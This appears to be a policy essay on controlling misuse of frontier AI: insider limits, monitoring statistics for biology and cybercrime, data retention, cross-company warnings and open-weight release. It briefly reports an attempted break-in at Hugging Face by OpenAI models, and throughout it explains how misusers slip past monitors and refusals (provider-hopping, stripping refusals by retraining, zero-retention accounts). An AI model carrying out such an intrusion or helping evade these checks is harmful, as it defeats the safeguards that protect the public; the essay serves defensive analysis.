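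Keeping a model inside the company that built it is the strictest form of tiered access. It would protect against scammers and terrorists about as well as any control could, unless somebody stole the model. But it would widen the gap between the company's leaders and everyone else, including the defenders, regulators and journalists who might otherwise restrain them. Anthropic told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases.

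### Secrecy, theft and insiders

More openness about internal models would make it harder for a few people to use one in secret. Anthropic's policy provides some of this openness. If the company finds that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated AI research or from sabotage by the AI itself, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. It also promises to show its full risk reports to at least 200 employees and to let staff report violations anonymously. Anyone running an illicit project would then have to hide it from many colleagues. But 30 days could be a long time if the model speeds up research, and colleagues who know about an abuse still need the power to stop it.

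Better security for a model's weights protects against outsiders who might steal them. How much security a developer thinks it needs depends partly on which actors it fears. Google recommends a moderately high level for models that cross its threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, partly because the actors who would gain most are unlikely to be capable thieves. Anthropic recommends protection that would defeat even well-resourced attackers where the concern is new chemical and biological weapons. Security against theft does not restrain a chief executive who is entitled to use the model, or a government that legally takes control of the company.

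Limits on insiders address that problem more directly. Anthropic recommends that once AI can automate AI research, developers should stop any employee, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around the rules on use. This would probably require monitoring and dividing up access, so that no one person could use or modify the model without others knowing. The recommendation is for the whole industry, so Anthropic hasn't committed to meeting it alone. Under its current policy, the CEO and one other officer normally decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and a separate trust must also approve if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risks that competitors already pose.

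Google currently sees less need for such measures. It considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insider misuse of the capabilities in its misuse thresholds. That may be reasonable for an employee who wants to sell hacking tools, but it is less convincing for senior leaders, who have already passed the background checks and may control the access restrictions.

Refusals trained into a model could constrain powerful insiders too. If a chief executive asked the company's ordinary model to help plan a coup, it would probably refuse. The executive would need a version without the refusals, which developers keep for purposes such as testing. If several people had to approve any use of that version, and each use left a record, the executive would have to persuade or deceive them. Without reliable refusals, the company would have to restrict the ordinary model just as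 tightly, which would slow everyone's work.

Refusal works best when the request is plainly outrageous. But a leader can also gain power through many tasks that look routine, such as sorting police records or identifying faces in a crowd, and a model that refused all of them would be useless to honest officials. Refusals and approval rules protect against a government only while the company is free to keep them. A government that takes over the company can order the staff to remove both, and only courts, legislatures or voters could then stop it.

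## How much use has to be monitored, and how reliably?

Identity checks and approvals determine who may use a model, and monitoring lets the developer see what those people do and ban the ones who misuse it. How much misuse a developer has to catch depends largely on how many answers an attacker needs from the model. Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote most of a 2024 analysis for Redwood Research, argues there that biology and cybercrime therefore call for different monitoring.

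### A hundred chances to catch one team

Greenblatt imagines a small team that needs hundreds or possibly thousands of answers from an AI model to build a biological weapon. In this scenario, the developer leaves the relevant biology out of its main model's training. It offers a second model, trained on that biology, to identified customers at perhaps five times the price. Several AI monitors score every query to the second model, and human experts read the ones that look most suspicious.

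Suppose the experts have time to read only the most suspicious 0.1% of queries, and that each harmful query has a 5% chance of being among them. If an attack takes 100 queries, the chance that all of them go unnoticed is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. The developer therefore catches 99.4% of teams attempting this attack before they finish, even though it misses 95% of their queries.

These inputs are assumptions, not measurements, and the result is sensitive to them.

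| Chance of catching each harmful query | Teams caught within 10 queries | Within 30 | Within 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 99.4% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 99.997% |

If 30 queries are enough for an attack, the 5% monitor misses about a fifth of the teams. Greenblatt mentions that a model's ideas could be so good that between 1 and 30 queries would be dangerous, but thinks this probably wouldn't help much. That was easier to believe in 2024, before models began to outperform experts on some complex biological tasks. An agent can also carry out a long project from a single instruction, though a long project gives a monitor more to examine than a short answer does.

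Teams still learn something before the developer catches them. If each query has a 5% chance of exposing a team, the team gets about 19 answers on average before the query that exposes it.

A monitor that catches 5% of queries on average can also have a blind spot. Suppose it catches 10% of queries from half the teams but none from the other half, whose questions look like ordinary research. The average is still 5%, but half the teams finish. The 99.4% figure holds only if every query gives the developer an independent chance of catching the team. This is a good reason to use several different monitors, as Greenblatt proposes.

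### Two hundred teams

If 200 teams make 100 queries each, about 1.2 queries will get through on average, and the chance that at least one does is about 70%. A team whose query gets through receives the model's help but would still have to make the weapon.

Greenblatt raises this objection and replies that the developer can respond to the number of cases. For example, if the FBI had more than three open investigations into attempts to build biological weapons with the developer's models, the developer would have to close its biology service or make its monitoring much more reliable. Under this rule, if the teams come one after another and each investigation opens immediately, the chance that a team succeeds before the fourth investigation opens is about 2%. Raising the chance of catching each query from 5% to 10% would reduce the expected number of successful teams out of 200 from 1.2 to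 about 0.005.

The rule works only if the developer acts quickly. If a team can ask 100 questions in an afternoon and the experts take a week to read the suspicious ones, the team will have finished before any investigation begins. Greenblatt therefore suggests pausing users who have many queries awaiting review.

The developer also has to recognize which cases count. Anthropic disclosed five biology cases but does not claim that the scientists intended any harm, so it would be hard to say how many of the five should count toward a limit of three.

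*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) proposes a running estimate of risk, so that the developer doesn't have to wait for cases of misuse. The developer pays testers to try to get harmful requests answered and records how long they take, adding time whenever it would have banned them. It then compares the total with how long real attackers would probably be willing to spend. Testing continues after release, and the developer repairs its safeguards or restricts access before the estimated risk exceeds a set limit.

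The estimate depends heavily on experts' guesses about how patient attackers are. It also covers only novices with less than $30,000, so it would not apply to a group with the money and training of Aum Shinrikyo.

### Estimating cybercrime from a sample

For cybercrime, where AI mainly makes hackers' labor cheaper, Greenblatt suggests a much looser limit. To keep the damage below $100 million, the developer might be able to tolerate up to 100,000 harmful queries. This assumes that each query does $1,000 of damage on average, which is another guess.

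The developer has to know roughly how many of these queries there are, but it doesn't have to find them all. Suppose it handles a billion queries a month, of which 100,000 help cybercriminals. A random sample of a million would contain about 100 harmful queries, and usually between 80 and 120, so the developer could estimate the total to within about 20%. A cheap model could do the first check, and people could then read the few hundred queries it flagged and discard the mistakes. If the total came too close to the limit, the developer could start requiring identity checks.

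The same sample would be nearly useless against the team that wants a biological weapon. If the developer examines one query in a thousand at random, it has less than a 10% chance of seeing any of the team's 100 queries.

Greenblatt's plan against cybercrime adds two checks to random sampling. Monitors that cost little to run would check everything, and people might read the most suspicious 0.01%, a tenth of the share in the biology example.

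The $1,000 per query figure may be out of date, because a single instruction can now start an agent on a whole intrusion. A developer might do better to count tasks or victims. More importantly, a monthly total is useful only for cybercrime whose harm adds up over many small crimes. One attempt to shut down a power grid would hardly change the total, so the developer has to look for such attempts as carefully as it looks for work on a pathogen.

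### The channel nobody watches

If a developer misses a tenth of the misuse behind an additive harm, about a tenth of the damage remains. With a one-success harm, the outcome can depend almost entirely on unmonitored use. Suppose nine teams use a service that catches 99.4% of such teams, and one more team uses a service with no monitoring. On average, 1.05 teams get through, and perfect monitoring of the first service would only reduce this to 1.

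Large developers check most use in some way. OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lists classifiers (models trained to recognize forbidden content), reasoning models, blocklists and a method that recognizes copies of known files. Human reviewers then look at flagged activity in context because, as OpenAI explains elsewhere, automated systems can miss a user's intent. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that Anthropic automatically blocks requests to its most capable models for help with ransomware or mass data theft.

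Outsiders have had little way to tell how well such systems work. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) compared monitoring products that anyone can use, but noted that nobody had published an evaluation of the large developers' own systems. So there was no public figure to replace Greenblatt's 5%.

A monitor that checks each request separately can't combine weak evidence of misuse from many requests. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, found that monitoring across accounts catches misuse earlier, though the advantage narrows as ordinary traffic grows. But a developer can compare requests over days or weeks only if somebody stores them, and many business customers have contracts for *zero data retention*, under which the developer deletes each request after answering it.

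Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed publicly in 2026 about contracts that exempt customers from data retention. In June, Anthropic stopped offering zero retention for its strongest models because, according to its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, some attacks become visible only across many requests. In August, OpenAI promised in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* to keep the exemption, and previewed an automated system that would look for patterns in records that the customer holds.

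Anthropic then moved much closer to OpenAI's position. In September, its *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* announced a similar system, developed with more than 100 customers.

| Arrangement for business customers | Who holds the requests | Who examines a warning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default | OpenAI, for up to 30 days | OpenAI's systems and reviewers |
| OpenAI, zero retention with the new system | The customer | The customer; OpenAI learns only the type and severity |
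| Anthropic's strongest models, default | Anthropic or the cloud provider, for 30 days | Anthropic's systems and approved reviewers |
| Anthropic's new system, with customer storage | The customer | The customer; no Anthropic employee has to review it |

Until Anthropic's new system is ready, eligible companies can use its Fable models for internal business applications with zero data retention. Filters still check every request as it arrives, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*. These exemptions are for businesses; ordinary ChatGPT subscribers never had zero retention, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

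Exempting a few hundred banks would hardly affect the total amount of fraud. For a one-success harm, it matters much more who can use the exempt accounts. Warning an exempt customer, such as a bank, is useful if somebody has stolen an employee's password, but much less useful if the customer itself is responsible for the misuse or sells access to people the developer knows nothing about.

In one of the biology cases, a platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian and military institutions, in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic reports that the platform used a zero-retention service, which hid the content of its users' requests. OpenAI reserves the right to end a customer's exemption in order to investigate or prevent severe harm, but it must first notice a problem.

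### When one company warns another

A single developer often sees only part of an operation. In February 2026, OpenAI observed that misuse is seldom limited to one platform and sometimes involves several companies' models. The operator of a network of dating apps, for example, used Claude to play more than 4,700 invented people, while other companies' models handled pictures and shorter replies. Anthropic banned the accounts, shared its findings with the other AI companies, and sent details of the apps to Apple and Google.

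It also warned other AI companies and governments about the biology platform, which had been sending a competitor's model the requests that Claude refused. The operator was using Claude again within days of the ban.

Suppose five companies offer equally useful models and each catches 99.4% of teams. A team that starts again with another company after every ban has about a 3% chance of getting through somewhere. If the first company's warning lets the other four recognize the team and turn it away, the chance stays at 0.6%. But if one of the five catches only half the teams, then without warnings a team that tries them all has a better than even chance of getting through. Warnings then help only if the team goes to a stricter company first.

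For harms that need only one success, the weakest monitoring at any company therefore matters more than the average. Customers may push companies toward weaker monitoring, because a biologist who keeps losing access to one model has a reason to pay for a less cautious one. Greenblatt's methods don't help with models that people run on their own computers.

### What misuse reports leave out

Developers' reports on misuse describe a small and unusual selection of cases. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases for its September report, not typical ones. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains eight case studies, while Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) reports that the company banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, though these include violations of every kind.

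Larger collections are selective too. Guru and colleagues chose their 832 accounts because Anthropic knew enough about them to classify their techniques. The share they rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year they studied to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain some of the rise.

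The September report gives a more informative figure on coverage. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, but some could also have had harmful uses. Because the search covered a defined group over a defined period, Anthropic could repeat it and see whether the number changes.

The same report shows that a filter can work as its developer intended and still miss worrying research. In three of the five biology cases, Anthropic's filter let most or all of the work through. Anthropic had built the filter to keep known weapons from novices, but these users were experts whose work on toxins and virus genes could equally have led to medicines. The company concluded that the only safe way to offer such advanced biology help is through programs for trusted users.

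Developers could estimate how much misuse they miss by comparing the cases they find themselves with the cases others report. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* says the company finds cases through its own detection tools and enforcement team, and through outside partners and public information. Suppose partners report 20 misusers in a year, and the company's tools had already found 15 of them. The tools then catch roughly 75% of misusers, so if they found 300 in total, they probably missed about 100. The number missed could be higher, because partners and tools may both be more likely to notice the most careless people. Still, outsiders would learn more from such an estimate than from another case study.

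### Ten thousand innocent suspects

Even an accurate monitor will mostly flag innocent people if the misuse it is meant to detect is very rare. Suppose a model has ten million users, of whom ten want to build a biological weapon. A monitor has a 99% chance of flagging each of those ten and a 0.1% chance of flagging anyone else. It will flag all or nearly all of the ten, along with about 10,000 innocent people, so about one flagged user in a thousand is guilty. If human reviewers then clear 99% of the innocent people, about 100 of them remain, and about ten out of eleven users still flagged are innocent.

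Now suppose the same monitor is used to detect fraud, and 10,000 of the ten million users are scammers. It flags 9,900 scammers and 9,990 innocent people, so about half the people it flags are scammers. A developer could reasonably ask all of them to verify their identity, though it would be unreasonable to report everyone flagged in the first example to the FBI.

Greenblatt's separate biology service reduces this problem. If 10,000 people use it, the monitor flags about ten innocent people instead of 10,000, and experts can review each one carefully. But its users give up a good deal of privacy. If experts read 0.1% of queries, a biologist who asks 1,000 questions a year can expect them to read one, and someone who studies dangerous viruses can expect them to read many more. Greenblatt also suggests that developers consider temporarily banning close associates of anyone they ban, so a researcher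 could lose access because of something a colleague did.

Appeals give some evidence of how often bans are mistaken. In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals, and overturned 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of those appealed. If wrongful bans were as common among people who didn't appeal, there would have been about 47,000 in total. The true number is probably lower, since innocent people have more reason to appeal, but it could easily be far higher than 1,700, since some of them may have switched to another chatbot instead.

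### Who may read the requests

Greenblatt thinks developers should tell people not to expect privacy when they use powerful models, much as they wouldn't expect it when emailing a contractor. Many organizations can't accept that. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that a company can promise not to train on a hospital's data and still have the data. Thieves can steal stored requests, and courts can demand them. In a copyright case brought by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs that it would normally have deleted, including some that users had already erased.

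Many businesses also declined to use Fable 5 because of Anthropic's rule, according to the same article, and the ARC Prize Foundation wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because the rule would have exposed its secret questions. Anthropic recognized in August that the rule could hurt its business if competitors didn't adopt it too. A developer that monitors more strictly than its competitors may therefore lose customers to them.

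By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can read flagged ones, and the system records each time they do in a log they can't change. The company deletes everything else after 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

Storing the records with the customer protects them better from the developer's employees and from anyone who breaks into the developer's systems. The monitoring software still has to read the records, so they aren't fully private. Neither of the two companies had published an independent audit of the design when they announced their new systems, so customers had to take much of this on trust.

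The privacy objection is strongest where developers would store everyone's conversations to prevent an additive harm such as fraud. A developer can estimate the amount of fraud from a random sample of conversations with the names removed, and banks can stop many fraudulent payments without reading any chats. Close monitoring is easier to justify for dangerous biology, and a developer can limit it to the few people who ask for that kind of help.

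Hacking is harder to separate from other uses. A developer might be able to keep dangerous biology out of its main model, but Greenblatt doubts that it could do the same with the ability to commit cybercrime. To catch the rare attacker who could shut down a power grid, the developer may have to compare the requests of millions of programmers over several weeks. Those records would be worth stealing, because they would show what companies are building and where their software is weak.

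## When can model weights be released openly?

Monitoring of this kind works only while a model stays on its developer's servers. Once the weights are public, every actor has the model, and the developer can no longer choose who uses it, see what they do with it or take it back. Users can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards. Refusals still have some value even if they can be removed. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, assumes that skilled attackers will remove them but that they can deter casual misusers. Refusals should therefore do more against harms that grow with the number of actors than against a determined group.

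An actor who has a model's weights may still lack the hardware to run it. The most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). For this reason, Tse, Galeev and colleagues expect mainly well-resourced actors to misuse the largest models (2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*). But an attacker can also rent a model from a company that hosts it. AISI estimated that a long attack on a simulated network using the open-weight GLM-5.2 cost about $46 at advertised prices. Hosts can monitor their customers, though an attacker can look for one that doesn't.

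### What does one more model add?

The *marginal risk* of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and tools allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) proposed a way to assess it, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) summarizes in six steps. The analyst specifies the threat, assesses the risk without open models, assesses the defenses without open models, estimates how much risk the release adds, asks how hard it would be to defend against that added risk, and states the assumptions.

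In 2024, this method showed that open models added little to the risk from automated searches for software flaws, but considerably to the risk from sexual deepfakes, which looked hard to defend against. The result for software flaws is out of date because models can now find and exploit them by themselves. The deepfake result shows that open release can considerably increase the risk from an additive harm.

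One more open model probably adds little to most fraud. If scammers already have five open models that write convincing messages in any language, a sixth of the same quality gives them almost nothing new. Banks' and platforms' defenses work regardless of which model wrote the messages. A new model would add more risk if it were the first open one that could, for example, imitate a relative's voice throughout a live phone call. Tse and colleagues point out that users of open models can remove the watermarks that help platforms recognize AI-generated content.

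If a single successful attempt is enough to cause the harm, the first release above a dangerous capability threshold may carry most of the risk. Suppose that 100 groups a year try to start an epidemic, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without AI and a 1 in 1,000 chance with a sufficiently capable model. When the first such model becomes openly available, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.1% to 9.5%. A second, equally capable model adds almost no risk unless it is easier to run or has knowledge that the first lacks. Its developer can truthfully say that the marginal risk is tiny, even though the yearly chance of an epidemic is still about 9.5%.

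### Twenty small steps

Capabilities often improve gradually, without crossing an obvious threshold. Suppose each of the same 100 groups starts with a 1 in 100,000 chance, and every new open model raises that chance by a quarter.

| Open releases so far | Yearly chance of an epidemic | Part added by the latest release |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | – |
| 5 | 0.3% | 0.06 percentage points |
| 10 | 0.9% | 0.2 percentage points |
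| 15 | 2.8% | 0.6 percentage points |
| 20 | 8.3% | 1.6 percentage points |

Every developer in this series can say that its model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, yet the total risk rises more than eightyfold. A laboratory trial would be unlikely to detect any single step, because even Active Site's trial with novices would probably have missed a doubling of the odds, and each step here is much smaller.

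In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) warned that a series of releases could bring open models to dangerous levels without any clear jump. They recommended that developers consider a model's absolute risk as well as its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to that of existing models. The two can conflict. If an open model already exceeds a limit on absolute risk, a new model that merely matches it would also exceed the limit, but blocking the new one would protect hardly anyone. An absolute limit therefore does the most good if developers apply it before any open model crosses it.

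In November 2026, the American company Reflection AI released an open-weight model, Beam, after judging it mainly by marginal risk. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates Beam's effect on biological weapons as "Limited", meaning it doesn't materially expand the threat compared with similar open models. On a test of practical knowledge about dangerous human pathogens, Beam scored 61%, the highest of 13 open models. But GLM-5.2 scored 60.7%, and all 13 beat SecureBio's 31% reference score for human experts. Beam came eleventh on two tests of planning how to obtain DNA.

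These results support Reflection AI's claim that Beam adds little. They are less reassuring about open models in general, because the comparison models already scored far above the expert reference. But high scores on written questions don't show that a model can help a novice complete the laboratory work. Reflection AI also ran a trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus with help from either Beam or Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model. The trial had only 20 participants and involved no laboratory work, so it couldn't settle the question.

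### Deliberately making a model worse

Tests of an open model's published version may understate the danger, because anyone can retrain the model. So before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as they could. They assumed an attacker with expert knowledge and over a million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They trained one version for biology and another for hacking, and reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero.

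The biology version improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it led by one point. In SecureBio's tests, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1 with web browsing. Human experts were better at finding errors in laboratory procedures. The extra training in hacking helped very little, and no version completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

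OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) used Wallace and colleagues' work to assess both absolute and marginal risk. OpenAI concluded that an attacker couldn't raise the model to the company's High threshold in biology or hacking. It also found that on most biology tests, some existing open model already scored about as well. But the researchers hadn't retrained the rival models, so they probably underestimated what attackers could already do with them.

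Thinking Machines, another American developer, also retrained its Inkling models to see how dangerous they could become. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the company explains that it can't treat refusals as a lasting safeguard. Its outside testers didn't find that Inkling's capabilities would meaningfully increase risk beyond that of existing open models.

A worst-case test estimates what a skilled attacker could get out of a model, but less skilled attackers can also use what that attacker produces. Tse and colleagues note that one person can retrain an open model and publish the result. A million dollars' worth of expert work could then make misuse easier for thousands of people who could never have done that work themselves.

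A reassuring test of one model also doesn't show that its successors are safe to release. The gpt-oss results are over a year old, and Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High threshold if progress continued.

### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can make retraining harder by removing dangerous material before the model learns it. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several small language models from scratch, some of them without texts on biology that attackers could misuse. The strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of all documents. The filtered models did poorly on questions used as a proxy for dangerous biological knowledge, but did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated tasks.

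The safeguard also lasted much longer than earlier ones, which usually fail within several hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text. A group would need a good deal of text and skill to restore the missing knowledge, so filtering raises the barrier to entry.

The gap left by filtering is easier to fill when a user can supply the missing information. When O'Brien and colleagues included dangerous facts with a question, as a search tool might, the filtered models could use them. None of the defenses in their study withstood retraining combined with supplied information. Filtering may therefore protect less as agents get better at searching, although it still helps with information that is hard to find.

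Partly filtering training data may achieve very little. OpenAI roughly halved the text from several biology datasets in gpt-oss's training data, but Wallace and colleagues found no clear effect on its biology scores. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues' results, because their filters removed far more of the relevant text and their models were much smaller. Hacking is harder to filter out because, as Greenblatt argued, it is difficult to separate from ordinary programming.

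### Testing China's open models

Governments have begun to test leading Chinese open-weight models themselves. In July 2026, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examined Kimi K3 shortly before its developer, Moonshot AI, was due to publish the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well behind the best American models. In tests on 41 known flaws in widely used browser software, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run arbitrary code, while the strongest models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

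Kimi K3 was still better at cyberattacks than earlier open models. In AISI's simulated 32-step attack, it reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2, which had come out a month earlier. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The evaluators concluded that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it initial access, and its safeguards didn't stop it from attempting such attacks.

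This looks like a step in the kind of series Wallace and colleagues feared. CAISI had reported that an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. Someone who compared each model only with its predecessor would not find either step alarming, but small companies now face an open model that can sometimes carry out an entire intrusion.

Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights under a custom license, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*. A license may influence companies that fear lawsuits, but ransomware gangs can ignore it.

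### The case for release

Open weights let people study and use a model without its developer's permission. Some research on how models work requires direct access to their parameters, and AISI uses open models for safety research. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to anyone. Smaller companies can build on it without paying to train it, which gives the largest developers more competition.

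Users of a closed model depend on its developer and on the developer's government. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it shut off both models worldwide, according to Khawam's *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026). Nobody could have shut off a model already running on users' own computers. Open weights limit the power of developers and governments, though the few actors with the strongest unreleased models and the most computing power keep a large advantage.

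Open-weight models can also help defenders. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, used them to help fight off an attempted break-in by OpenAI models.

Commey's model shows when this argument works. Withholding a model delays only those who have no other way to get an equivalent. The extra capability that release gives an actor, t years later, is

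q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the actor and λ is the rate at which the actor would otherwise find a substitute. In one set of illustrative figures, skilled attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find one and ordinary defenders about 1.43 years. A year after release, skilled attackers have gained 39% of the model's usefulness to them and defenders have gained 50%. The rest is what they could have expected to have anyway.

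But open release gives casual attackers nearly 100% of a model's benefit, because they can't steal the model or build a substitute. The argument that release helps defenders more than attackers is therefore stronger for espionage by states than for harms that grow with the number of small criminals. In biology, a group like Aum Shinrikyo might also lack a substitute, and open release would then give it almost the full benefit too. Commey stresses that release isn't necessarily better even where it helps defenders more than skilled attackers, because casual misuse and irreversible losses can outweigh that advantage.

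### The case for waiting

A developer can release a model in stages instead of choosing between immediate release and permanent secrecy. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of release based on demonstrated safety and context rather than ideology or precedent. A developer could first give access to vetted defenders, then offer the public an API, and publish the weights once defenses are ready. Until then, it could learn from actual misuse at each stage and still withdraw the model.

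The first stage helps only if defenders finish their work before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders need three months on average, and skilled attackers find substitutes at the rate in the earlier example, a one-month head start gives a defender about a 27% chance of finishing first under Commey's assumptions. Six months gives 74%, but a year gives only 80%, because attackers are increasingly likely to have found a substitute by then. So the first stage must be long enough for defenders to do their work, but extending it beyond some point achieves little.

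Staged release gives defenders a head start, which is more useful for fixing software flaws than for countering a model that helps design pathogens with no vaccine.

### The case for refusing

The best argument against releasing such a model is that the developer can't undo the release. If the model turns out to make epidemics much easier to cause, the danger lasts as long as the copies do, whereas waiting a year and then releasing a harmless model deprives the public of a year of benefits. Tests are too imprecise to rule out releasing a dangerous model by mistake. Tse and colleagues therefore want lower danger thresholds for open models than for closed ones, whose developers can still monitor use and restrict access. Their contributors' organizations include Z.ai, which develops the open-weight GLM models, so this view isn't held only by companies that keep their models closed.

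Refusing to release a model's weights can help even if a competitor later releases something similar. In the example with 100 groups, the first dangerous model raised the yearly chance of an epidemic to 9.5%. If its developer refuses and another company releases an equivalent six months later, the refusal avoids nearly all of a 4.9% chance of an epidemic during those six months and gives governments time to improve DNA screening. Once ten equivalent models are available, an eleventh developer's refusal makes almost no difference.

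Setting the threshold for withholding weights too low would keep useful models from researchers and defenders for little gain in safety. Even if one developer refuses to release its weights, others can still release theirs.

### The most optimistic developer decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg described the resulting problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). Suppose several well-meaning people can each take the same action alone, and each judges its value independently. Even if the action would do more harm than good, one of them may overestimate its value and go ahead. This becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

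Suppose that publishing a certain kind of model would be a mistake, and that each developer able to build one has a 16% chance of wrongly concluding that publishing is worthwhile. The chance that at least one developer releases such a model is 16% with one developer, 58% with five, and 97% with twenty. This is the at-least-one formula again, applied to developers instead of attackers. The number of actors therefore matters even for a harm that only a few people would ever try to cause, because having more developers makes it more likely that those people get the model.

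Once the most optimistic developer has published its model weights, more cautious developers can release theirs without adding much danger. Each of these later decisions may be reasonable on its own, although most of the cautious developers would have preferred that nobody go first.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest that people in this position should give weight to the judgment of others. If nineteen developers with similar evidence have held back, the twentieth should consider that it may be too optimistic. Deferring can also be a mistake, since the lone dissenter is sometimes right. The calculation assumes that developers' errors are independent. Developers who rely on the same biology tests may all be wrong, which makes it less likely that only one of them errs but doesn't make a release any safer. Commercial pressure can also push all their judgments toward release.

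### The rules in three places

A binding rule could prevent the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone, but only if it covered every country with capable developers.

The United States reviews closed models more closely than American open ones. In August 2026, the government introduced a voluntary review of frontier models before release, which reportedly exempts US open-weight models (Hess, 2026, *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*). The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds alone, because a developer can still fix or withdraw a closed model after release. It makes more sense as a way to help American companies compete with free Chinese models.

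Stricter American rules would face opposition. Nvidia organized an open letter against limits on open weights. OpenAI and Google signed it after some delay, but Anthropic did not (Masnick, 2026, *Anthropic Says It’s Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*). Anthropic still opposes a blanket ban, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). A licensing system could also be challenged in court, because it is unclear whether the US Constitution protects model weights as speech. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) recommends building speech protections into any licensing system despite this uncertainty.

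The European Union's AI Act of 2024 excuses the developers of open models from some documentation duties. The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Their developers must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but the Act doesn't forbid them to publish weights. Training computation is only a rough guide to danger. Beam came first on the pathogen test, although its initial training took about a third of the EU's threshold by a common rule of thumb. Later training would add to that amount.

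China could stop its companies from publishing weights but has not done so. In a July 2026 speech, President Xi Jinping called for openness in AI but also for security and control. Webster thinks the government hasn't yet decided how to balance these goals, and that cyberattacks on Chinese interests could make it stricter. Policy analysts quoted in the South China Morning Post warned in July that a change might be imminent (Shen, 2026, *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models*). But in late November, People's Daily praised Moonshot's release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it called the largest open-source model in the world (*China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem*, 2026).
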